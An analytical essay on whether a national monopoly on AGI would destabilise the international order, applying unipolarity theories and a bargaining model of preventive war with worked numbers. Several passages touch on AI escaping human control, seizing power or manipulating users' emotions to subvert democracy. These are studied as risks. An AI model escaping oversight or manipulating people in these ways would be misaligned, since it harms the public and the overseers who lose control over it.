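# Whether a National Monopoly on Artificial General Intelligence Could Destabilise the International Order

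## What an AGI monopoly is and how it could disturb relations between states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI monopoly would be a period in which one state, or companies under its jurisdiction, has AGI and no rival has anything comparable. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about how a monopoly, or even the expectation of one, would affect the international order, meaning the distribution of power among states and the rules and institutions that regulate their dealings. Some expect a war to prevent the monopoly, or expect one government to dominate all the others. Others think a single dominant power could keep the peace. Still others expect rivals to catch up quickly and little to change. Most of this writing focuses on the United States and China.

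The international order is already under strain. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a research programme at the American policy institute RAND, Mitre and Predd point out that AGI may arrive just as the postwar consensus erodes and great powers return to open competition. Some of the instability that people would later blame on AGI might therefore have happened without it.

### AGI, superintelligence and the missing threshold

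Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition affects when a monopoly would begin. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual milestones into four: AI that matches people at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science, at all cognitive work, and at all work, including physical work. It suggests that AI might reach them in that order. If so, a state could automate AI research well before it had AGI in the cognitive-work sense, and its rivals would have reason to worry as soon as it automated that research.

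Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. People often confuse it with AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

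The article followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra that month. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Within days of those remarks, OpenAI also reported that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify the result. The existence of this internal model matters more for relations between states than the dispute over the term "AGI", because a country's strongest system may be one that nobody outside a single company has used.

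A monopoly might have no visible starting date. Mitre and Predd call the threshold "potentially unknowable". The people whose views the Federation of American Scientists collected (FAS, 2026) think the dangers grow as systems gain reasoning ability, autonomy and research skill, and do not depend on a single milestone. Governments would be acting on estimates, so a rival could wrongly believe that a monopoly exists or fail to notice a real one.

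An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting AI speeds it up further, might turn a modest lead into an enormous one. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the field could be close to recursive self-improvement, in which models build stronger models without human involvement. Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

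### A lead, a monopoly and domination

A country has a lead in AGI when its rivals have systems of the same kind but its own best ones are better. It has a monopoly when its rivals have nothing comparable. A monopoly becomes domination when the holder can impose its will on everyone else. Each step from lead to monopoly to domination needs its own evidence, which people arguing about AGI often don't give.

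The standard term for the most extreme degree of advantage is a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of "technological and other advantages" great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy, so a state that can devastate its rivals but cannot protect itself from their retaliation does not meet Bostrom's definition.

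*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a route by which an AGI project might go through an intelligence explosion to superintelligence, and only then to world dominance. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and block anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls these examples speculative. On this account, the project's lead would depend on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can manage without outside suppliers. Without an intelligence explosion, the argument that the project could dominate the world fails, although a state could still hold an AGI monopoly and benefit from it. In a report for RAND, Sytsma uses a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for an early lead that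 keeps reinforcing itself and does not require conquest.

### Whose monopoly it would be

A "national" monopoly on AGI would probably start as the property of one or a few firms, because so far it is companies that build AI systems. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology firms at some $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP, and expect companies and governments worldwide to invest almost $1 trillion in data centres.

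Forethought doubts that a firm could keep such power to itself. The firm's government starts with far more hard power (soldiers, police, the law), can monitor the firm, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once the stakes become clear. A rival state can reason the same way, so planners in Beijing would care less about what the American government owns today than about what it could take and how quickly.

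Officials and executives have given rivals little reason to think otherwise. Negele and colleagues quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", and a Biden-era memorandum that treats losing the technological edge as a grave harm to national security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, write that countries have a growing security stake in developing the most capable systems. A foreign ministry that treated AGI development as only a private business matter would be taking a large risk.

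Still, a government does not automatically have the capabilities of its companies. It would need time to take over a firm's AGI project, and Forethought expects a government project that began this way to be hasty. The firm could also end the monopoly immediately by releasing its model as open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware could download and run its trained parameters. Or the firm could be more powerful than the government. Forethought worries that the chief executive or the firm's own governance would by default control a privately built AGI, which might make one person a de facto dictator. The monopoly would then not be national, though other countries might not find that out until late.

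### How capability might become power

Having AGI is not the same as having power over other states. The most useful account of how one could lead to the other is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. These mechanisms can weaken a country as well as strengthen it. CNAS describes the method as "informed speculation" and assumes, but does not predict, that AGI will arrive.

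A state with a monopoly on AGI might outgrow its rivals economically. The supply of human workers limits output, and machines that could do everything people do at lower cost would lift that limit. Estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Negele and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI would add between 1.1% and 1.6% to GDP in total over ten years, with forecasts of well over 10% a year. They also note that governments might slow automation to protect jobs or tax revenue.

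Influence over information is harder to quantify. Negele and colleagues describe AI assistants that manage people's daily affairs and could subtly steer their emotions and behaviour, including to subvert democratic processes. If one country supplied the assistants that people in every other country used, its government would have a means of persuading them, whether or not it chose to use it.

The strongest claims concern military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that automated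 scientists would create a similar gap by doing decades of weapons research in a few years. But Negele and colleagues report that critics of the analogy also blame the rout on Iraq's isolation and its poor training, command and morale. The same technological gap would give less of an advantage against an opponent without those weaknesses.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, is even more doubtful. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, he argues that AGI could outperform people by making better or faster decisions, but that existing political and military realities limit the value of either advantage.

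An AGI monopoly could also harm the state that holds it if that state lost control of its AI. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and the first state to deploy AGI widely would be the first to run that risk at scale. Negele and colleagues distinguish between a system that seizes control and a society that comes to depend on AI until it can no longer oversee it. Either would also affect other countries, so rivals would have little reason to welcome it.

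AGI could also weaken the leading country's advantage by causing political turmoil at home. Wages might collapse while the owners of computing hardware and models grew rich, or a small group might seize the state using AI systems that obey only its members. A government in such a crisis might be unable to use its advantage abroad, or it might become more dangerous, and there is no obvious way to predict which.

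CNAS warns that states may be unable to convert AGI into power. AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If an AGI designs a superb missile, the state still has to build the factory, train the crews and find a use for the missile, and an older one may do the job for less. Forethought considers a similar outcome possible, in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up, real-world effects come slowly and governments adapt without much difficulty.

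### Four things "destabilise" can mean

Writers who agree that a monopoly would be destabilising may have quite different events in mind.

One danger is a war to prevent the monopoly. States that expect to end up at a rival's mercy may act while they still can. Negele and colleagues describe measures that escalate from racing harder, through export controls and cyberattacks on data centres, to preventive war, which they note has been historically rare. Forethought adds the theft of model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The stronger side may also consider intervening. CNAS advises American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. None of this requires a monopoly to exist. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see the danger in an all-out race whose participants expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.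 Mueller therefore thinks preventive conflict should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers recognise how limited the advantage is. This offers little reassurance if leaders overestimate it.

Once the monopoly was in place, a state with a large enough advantage could coerce others, dictating terms on territory, trade or forms of government. Forethought imagines a project that manoeuvres other countries into doing what it wants without using force, in which case the world might look calm from the outside.

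Rules and alliances could also break down without a war or an ultimatum. States keep agreements partly because they will need each other again, and a government with an unlimited supply of automated labour and soldiers might need its allies much less. Negele and colleagues write that states without AGI would have no credible guarantee that anyone would respect their core interests. Those states might also break rules themselves. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, although the United States has long complained of Chinese theft of its intellectual property.

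The least confrontational outcome is lasting dependence, which requires no threats. Negele and colleagues picture a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which many economies run on foreign systems and the makers decide who gets access and on what terms. The takers might even grow richer than they are now while losing the ability to refuse those terms.

Avoiding one of these outcomes could bring about another. Complete domination could end war between great powers but make everyone else's dependence permanent, while preserving the old distribution of power could require a preventive war. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a study from the Canadian think tank CIGI, therefore lists war between AI superpowers, tyranny by a single unconstrained actor and the relative decline of slow adopters as separate risks.

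### The case that dominance would keep the peace

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise of overwhelming advantage. "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," he writes, and he argues that superintelligence makes that preeminence more valuable. A comfortable lead would let the United States and its allies slow down for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point, whereas a country only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so. The leader could then enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint and backed the bargain with military power.

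This argument has some merit, since a close race gives both sides a reason to cut corners, and somebody has to enforce a ban on dangerous technology. But the historical parallel is weaker than it looks, because two rivals upheld the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, without a monopolist to impose it. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and Moscow was one of its sponsors. The argument also depends heavily on who wins. Aschenbrenner expects the same power in a dictator's hands to bring conquest and permanent tyranny, and a Chinese official who accepted that premise and distrusted Washington would have good reason to resist an American lead. Any peace that dominance might bring would also begin only after the leader had got safely through the race. Partly in response, Forethought proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project and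 offer outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

### Evidence about something that has never happened

No AGI monopoly has ever existed, so researchers rely on partial substitutes with different faults. Theories of international relations describe how dominant states and their rivals behave, but they were developed with armies and factories in mind. Formal models show exactly what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for instance, models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China, following the game theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons. Statistics on past wars provide base rates from earlier shifts in power, but AGI might shift power much faster. The United States had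 a monopoly on another transforming technology, nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, but those weapons could not do research or run factories as AGI could. Measurements of today's AI lead cannot settle what would happen to it after AGI, and crisis exercises record decisions made with nothing really at stake. Because these sources have different faults, agreement among several of them is stronger evidence than a clean result from any one. Where they conflict, the cause is often an assumption about AGI itself, such as how fast it would improve or how easily others could copy it.

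## Whether a world with one dominant state is stable: the theories

Most people who worry about an AGI monopoly expect its holder to end up far stronger than any other state. Scholars of international relations call such a world unipolar, and since the early 1990s they have argued about whether it lasts and whether it is peaceful. Almost all of their work on this is about the United States after the Soviet collapse, the only modern example.

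Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, count a state as dominant only if it excels in population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and the competence of its institutions. By this standard, an AGI monopoly would not immediately make the world unipolar, because the state holding it would first have to use the technology to gain whichever of these strengths it lacked. The paper also distinguishes resources from influence, since a state can account for half the world's military spending and still fail to get its way.

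In his 2011 article *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro no longer counts a world as unipolar once its leading state can control how every other state behaves abroad. He calls such a state a hegemon, a word other scholars use more loosely, and accepts that his theory would no longer apply.

### Waltz: why states resist concentrated power

Structural realists explain states' behaviour mainly by how power is distributed among them. They expect other states to resist a single dominant one, and Waltz explained why in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself. A much stronger state could hurt the others, and even if it behaves well today, it may not later. Some states therefore build up their own strength (internal balancing) or combine with others (external balancing). Waltz's examples include the reactions to Louis XIV,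 Napoleon and Hitler.

Waltz writes that the United States may believe it acts for peace and justice, but that powerful states define those words to suit themselves, and that a century of American intervention in Central America gives other countries reason to doubt its intentions. He also thinks a dominant state with no rival behaves erratically, because domestic politics takes over its foreign policy. By his account, the United States stayed out of the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. Dominant states also tend to take on too many tasks abroad and exhaust themselves. Waltz concludes that unipolarity is the least durable arrangement of power.

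He allowed some large exceptions, which matter more for AGI than the rule does. A leading state may suppress balancing, as he thought the United States had done in Europe. Weak and divided states may be unable to combine against a leading state however much it provokes them, which he thought had long been true of the Western Hemisphere. He also predicted that a new balance would form but could not say when, which makes the prediction very hard to refute.

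### Kindleberger, Gilpin and Ikenberry: why a leader might supply order

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression became so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his account, steadying the economy required a country to keep buying other countries' goods, keep lending when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a banking panic.

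*Hegemonic Stability Theory*, an assessment of the idea that grew out of this work, attributes the problem to free-riding. Every country benefits from a stable world economy whether or not it helps to maintain it, so small and medium-sized countries leave that task to others. Only a dominant country has enough power and enough at stake to do it alone. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

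The political scientist Robert Gilpin accepted this reasoning but paid more attention to how trade affects states' power and security. He argued that the leader supports open markets out of self-interest. It has the most productive industry, so it gains most from them, and those gains help pay for its military position. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he added that leadership becomes more expensive over time while the leader's technology spreads to other states, until a challenger appears. Power transition theory covers that last step and concerns the danger when a rising state approaches the leader in power.

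G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war has reason to limit its own power, because it expects its advantage to shrink and forcing others to obey takes a lot of resources. It can bind itself to rules and joint institutions that give weaker states a say, and in return they accept its leadership and do not combine against it. The leading state gives up some immediate gains for an order that may last after its power declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this offer more credibly, because foreigners can watch their politics and lobby inside them. His main example is the United States after 1945, which bound itself through NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions.

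Waltz disagreed, arguing that strong states create institutions and use them as they like. He held that President Nixon broke with the Bretton Woods monetary system in 1971 because it no longer served American interests, and that NATO outlived its Soviet enemy mainly because Washington wanted it to. This is a fair objection to the idea that institutions can restrain a leading state against its will, but Ikenberry needs only the weaker claim that the state loses something by breaking the rules.

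Monteiro instead objects that the institutions Ikenberry credits for the peace date from the start of the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, and that this peace depends on the character of the United States rather than on unipolarity itself. If so, a Chinese AGI monopoly, or an American one under a very different government, might not come with the same bargain.

### Wohlforth and Monteiro: whether a large enough gap brings peace

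Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, while most scholars in the 1990s expected it to be short-lived and dangerous. In his view, the main threat to it was American withdrawal. Great powers had often fought over who would lead, but the American advantage was so large that no state could adopt a policy that required beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry. This removed a major cause of conflict. Other states would also compete less with each other, because the United States could settle any quarrel by taking a side. They would do better to go along with the United States than to balance against it.

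In his view, geography helped because the United States lies across an ocean, while the states that might catch up with it are close together in and around Eurasia. If one of them armed heavily, it would alarm its neighbours first.

Monteiro agrees that unipolarity rules out war between great powers, since there is only one, but objects that this leaves out most of the ways a war can start. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, and minor powers, which do not. In practice, the major powers are the states with nuclear weapons. They can safely accommodate the leader because it cannot destroy them without suffering unacceptable losses. A minor power lacks this protection, and in a unipolar world it has no other great power to sponsor it.

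Most minor powers give in to the leader. Some do not, often because it has allied with a neighbour they already distrust, and these arm themselves as best they can, ideally with nuclear weapons. The leader has good reason to stop them, since a nuclear arsenal would end its ability to coerce them more or less permanently. The minor power must then choose between fighting a war it will probably lose and giving up the weapons it wanted. Monteiro expects wars to follow even when the leader only wants to preserve the status quo, and also when it tries to improve its position. If it withdraws instead, the major powers may fight each other. His later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), again argues that American preponderance could last but would probably bring frequent conflict.

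### The record after 1991

In the two decades after the Soviet collapse, no group of major powers formed a military alliance against the United States, despite its enormous lead. Ikenberry and colleagues calculated that in 2006 the United States produced 27.5% of world GDP and accounted for 46% of world military spending, while devoting only about 4% of its own GDP to its military. China's shares of world GDP and military spending were 5.5% and 4%.

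This was awkward for realists such as Layne, who later recalled that he and Waltz had predicted a quick return to a world of several great powers. Waltz argued that the return was delayed because the Cold War had left only one great power, whereas earlier great wars had left several, which could form a new balance. He named China, Japan and a European or German-led coalition as candidates to become the next great powers, with Russia further off. He thought Japan was then the closest and expected it to acquire nuclear weapons eventually. A quarter of a century later, only China fits the forecast well.

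China fits it very well, though. Brooks and Wohlforth eventually dropped the term "unipolarity" because it was inadequate for measuring what had changed since 1991. They put China in a class by itself but still treated the United States as the only superpower. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) describes a system moving towards two great powers. So Wohlforth was right that the power gap would discourage challengers for a long time, and Waltz was right that it would eventually narrow. It narrowed because China grew rich, largely by trading with the United States and its allies, and balancing by alliance contributed very little.

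The period was not peaceful either. American forces fought four interstate wars between 1991 and 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro reports that great powers spent 59% of their years at war under unipolarity, compared with 18% in the multipolar era from 1816 to 1945 and 16% during the Cold War.

These percentages exaggerate how warlike the period of American dominance was compared with earlier periods. Monteiro counts "great power years", so a calendar year with six great powers counts six times, and a war that involves only one of them raises the average only slightly. In calendar time, wars involving a great power were most frequent in his data before 1945, when there were several great powers. There was about one every four years then, compared with one every fifteen during the Cold War and one every five and a half from 1990 to 2011. The war in Afghanistan covers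 11 of the 13 American war years, and it followed a terrorist attack, which is not one of the causes of war in his theory. Monteiro himself thinks the period since the Cold War is too short to test a theory like his.

Monteiro's cases are more persuasive than his averages. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would tolerate the invasion. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia counted on Russian help in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms. Monteiro's explanation of the Kargil War is weaker. India and Pakistan fought it while the United States was busy in Kosovo, but Pakistan had begun planning years earlier, and he acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence.

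Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, replies that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict, and that Monteiro neglects how domestic politics influences which countries the dominant state tries to remake. The distribution of power made the 2003 Iraq war possible, for example, but did not require it. The safest reading of these two decades is that a very large lead prevented war among the strongest states but did not protect weak states that defied the dominant state. This period is only one case, however, and every major power in it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

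### Whether states without AGI could balance

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the world would be unipolar at least temporarily, with only the United States and its allies having the strongest models. He favoured that outcome and thought the lead might last because AI can help build better AI. Waltz's theory suggests that other states would try to prevent this, but it is less clear that they could.

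Alliances work because military power adds up. If the leading state has a hundred divisions, four countries with thirty each can outnumber it. AGI is different because an alliance of states that lack it still lacks it. If AGI proved decisive in war or economic growth, forming alliances against the leading state (external balancing) would be much less useful.

States could still pool what they need to build AGI, such as chips, electricity, researchers and money, or withhold these things from the leader. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and the machines for making them come largely from the Netherlands, so the United States would depend on other countries at least in the early stages. But the countries with the most to withhold are mostly American partners. Japan or the Netherlands would have to decide that an American monopoly was more dangerous than helping China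 to end it, and Wohlforth's point about neighbours suggests that Japan, at least, would not.

A rival could also balance internally, by building AGI itself or stealing it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If so, an AGI monopoly is much less of a problem for Waltz's theory. Otherwise, balancing might be too slow. Waltz wrote that the new balance was forming slowly to people alive at the time but would look very quick in historical perspective. China took about thirty years to become a serious competitor, and an AGI lead that widened every month might be out of reach in much less time.

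AGI would also weaken one of his two reasons for expecting dominance to end, which is that dominant states exhaust themselves abroad. Garrisons, aid and administration use up people and money. A state with almost unlimited artificial labour could sustain far more of this activity, although it would still need energy and materials, and its voters might tire of foreign commitments anyway. AGI would strengthen his other reason, which is that other states fear unchecked power.

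### Whether the leader would still gain from restraint

In Gilpin's theory, the dominant state keeps markets open because it profits from them. A country whose machines did nearly all cognitive work, and eventually much physical work, would need foreign labour less. Even if it were better than every other country at everything, it would still gain something from trade, because its computing power would be limited and best used where it was most productive. But those gains might be small relative to its own economy. A country that would lose 1% of its income by cutting off trade with another country can threaten to do so far more easily than one that would lose 10%.

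Kindleberger's argument supports the opposite conclusion. A country that rich could stabilise the world economy more cheaply and would have little reason to care that others were free-riding. It could give away medicines, energy technology and scientific results at hardly any cost to itself. Forethought's proposed coalition of democracies relies partly on this. But the dominant country could also easily withdraw its help, and other countries would have less to offer in return for keeping it.

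Of these theories, Ikenberry's is the one an AGI monopoly could weaken most. In his bargain, the leading state accepts limits on its power because it expects to decline and because coercion takes a lot of resources. An AGI monopoly might remove both motives. A government that thought its lead was permanent would see no need to prepare for decline, and automated surveillance and soldiers could make it easier to force obedience than to win consent. Ikenberry also argues that democracies make more believable promises because their political systems are open. That advantage depends partly on a government needing its own citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and AGI could reduce that need. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, in which case other countries would lose the openness that made American promises more believable.

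However, Rendall and colleagues also note that AGI might let states make binding commitments that they cannot make now. A leading state could, for example, build AI systems that refused to help it break a treaty. Other states' confidence in these limits would depend on inspection, and those without AGI might be unable to tell whether the systems they were shown were the ones in use. The leading state would also have to offer the limits early, while it still needed something from the others.

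### Peace or submission

Wohlforth's argument seems to get stronger as the gap grows, since a challenge that was unwise in 1999 would be hopeless against a state with superintelligence. But the major powers' acceptance of American dominance after 1991 also had a lot to do with how safe they were. Monteiro distinguishes states that can safely accommodate the leader from states that cannot trust it. If AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, which is heavily disputed, China and Russia would move from the first group to the second while they still had their nuclear weapons. A lead somewhat larger than the American one could therefore be more dangerous.

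Minor powers would have the same choice as before, except that AGI, rather than the bomb, might protect them. The leader would have the same reasons to stop them from getting it, and perhaps stronger ones if it feared that a careless project could lose control of its AI.

Beyond some point, other states would be unable to resist the dominant one, and wars between states might therefore end. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Waltz's balancing would then stop for the same reason it stops inside an empire. The result would be peaceful if peace means only the absence of interstate war, but the dominant state could still coerce the others, and empires have had their own violence, including revolts and fights over succession.

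Writers on AGI disagree about how likely any of this is. If Mueller is right about the limits of AGI's advantages, no state would get that far ahead. Sarah Kreps, in *Racing toward Clarity* (2025), argues that faster AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might help to monitor arms agreements and reduce wars caused by misjudgement, but they still oppose a race. They worry most that superintelligent AI could escape control and itself take the top place in the hierarchy, a possibility that theories about states leave out. They want the United States to work on safety, with China where possible, and to avoid provoking a Chinese sprint that they do not think has begun.

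The years after 1991 are also a poor guide because the United States became the only superpower when its rival fell apart, which surprised most observers, so no government had to decide whether to try to prevent it. Governments would probably see an AGI monopoly coming, or think they did. A state that expected to be at the leader's mercy in three years would have to decide, while it could still act, how far to trust the leader's promise of restraint.

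## A bargaining model of war over an expected shift in power

A state that fears a rival's future AGI can bargain instead of submitting or going to war. It can demand territory, money or a share of the technology in return for staying peaceful, and the rival may agree, because a war would probably leave both of them worse off than the deal would. Political scientists who model war mathematically mostly try to explain why such bargains fail.

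### Why a bargain usually beats a war

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to fighting, so the puzzle is why states still go to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War then has an expected value of 0.48 for the stronger state and 0.32 for the weaker one, so any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than war would.

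Fearon thought that essentially two mechanisms could lead rational leaders to war. The first is private information. Each state knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to bluff, so its opponent may offer too little. The second is the commitment problem. No authority above states can enforce a deal, so a state cannot credibly promise to keep one it will later want to break.

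Most of the formal research that followed was about private information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objected that private information gives a strange account of some wars. It implies that Britain fought Germany in 1939 because it did not know how much Hitler wanted and therefore offered too little. But British leaders had been learning what Hitler wanted for years, and they became less willing to concede it as they learned more. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

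In Powell's alternative, war results from a large, rapid shift in power. To avoid war, a state that is about to become stronger must offer an opponent that is strong today at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting now. If it cannot concede all of that at once, it must promise to concede the rest later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If the shift is large and fast enough, the rising state will certainly want to refuse. The opponent foresees this and fights while it still has a good chance of winning, so war can occur even if neither side misjudges anything.

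### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both value income next period at 0.9 times the same income now (the discount factor), so the prize is worth 10 in total. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5, but from next period that probability falls to 0.1, perhaps because its rival will have AGI by then. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1 per period.

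If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. If it waits, its rival can offer at most the whole prize for the current period, worth 1. After that, a war would bring the declining state 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so its rival need not offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 in total, or 0.1 per period, so the declining state fights.

Both states could do better than this. If the rising state handed over 0.4 of the prize in every period, the declining state would be as well off as if it had fought. The rising state would keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it could expect from a war, even before counting its own losses. But the rising state would have no reason to keep handing over that share after the first period, and both states know that.

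The declining state keeps the peace if war would be destructive enough. If war costs it 0.45 per period, fighting now yields only 0.05, so it prefers to wait, and its rival can satisfy it with half of the current prize. It prefers to fight now only if war costs it less than 0.4 per period.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose war costs 0.1 again, but the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.05 per period, so that it takes eight periods to get from 0.5 to 0.1. War no longer occurs, because the rising state can compensate its opponent for each small loss as it comes, starting with 0.85 of the prize in the first period. The declining state ends up just as weak as before, but no single loss is too large for one period's prize to cover.

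In practice a government would not know whether the shift was coming. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability, and suppose that if the shift does not happen, its chance of winning a war stays at 0.5 and its rival must keep offering it 0.4. Waiting is then worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 0.4 per period, which is less than the 0.4 it could get from war if *q* is above one-sixth. So at the low cost of war, a government that thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would leave the balance of power unchanged would still attack. At a cost of 0.3, it would attack only if it thought the shift was more than about 44% likely.

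These numbers are invented, and some parts of the example fit AGI better than others. An intelligence explosion would be the kind of large, fast shift in power that makes bargains fail. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would probably be destructive enough that the declining state would wait rather than attack. It may be more tempted by an attack that looks less risky, such as sabotaging a few data centres, which its leaders might hope would remove the threat without starting a war. The example omits this option and the possibility that the sabotage would delay the rival by only a few months.

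The rising state might also offer something it could not take back, such as a copy of the AGI itself. This would solve the problem of trust, but only by giving away the lead. Powell treats bargaining over sources of future power as another form of the same commitment problem, and mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are similar, because a government that supplied them to avoid war would face a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

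### How likely a preventive attack over AGI is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The study's four variables are the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different ways of preventing it, the costs of each, and how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 430*, 2025).

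The last variable concerns the worked example's assumption that the rising state will take everything once it can. If the declining state believed that its rival would leave it more than a third of the prize after the shift, it would wait, even with the low cost of war. But leaders who see the rival as an enemy bent on destroying them will not expect even that much.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In their reasoning, as Clark quotes it, leaders might risk war only if they believed that AGI was about to shift power decisively and irrevocably, and that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could stop the shift without setting off a general war that would leave them no better off. Slow diffusion of AGI through the economy and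 the armed forces would lower the risk, because states that were behind would think they had time to catch up. Dispersed, hardened data centres would also lower it by making an attack less likely to work.

Calling the probability "low" is a judgement, and even a low probability of war between nuclear powers is alarming. The probability also depends on what leaders believe. The study found that it is highest if they expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Some AI companies and their supporters in government have been telling leaders to expect roughly that. Clark points out that informing policymakers about how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely.

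Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The worked example suggests why, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. Suppose a monopolist would win a war today with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.5 once its rival catches up. Its chance falls by 0.4, as the declining state's did, but it would fight at any cost below 0.8 per period, whereas the declining state would fight only at costs below 0.4. The monopolist has much more to gain from a war because it would probably win. It would also have seen AGI working, so it would be less likely to dismiss the coming shift as speculation.

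Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state fights because deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. A monopolist might reason this way about a rival's AGI project, particularly if guarding its monopoly meant monitoring every large data centre in the world.

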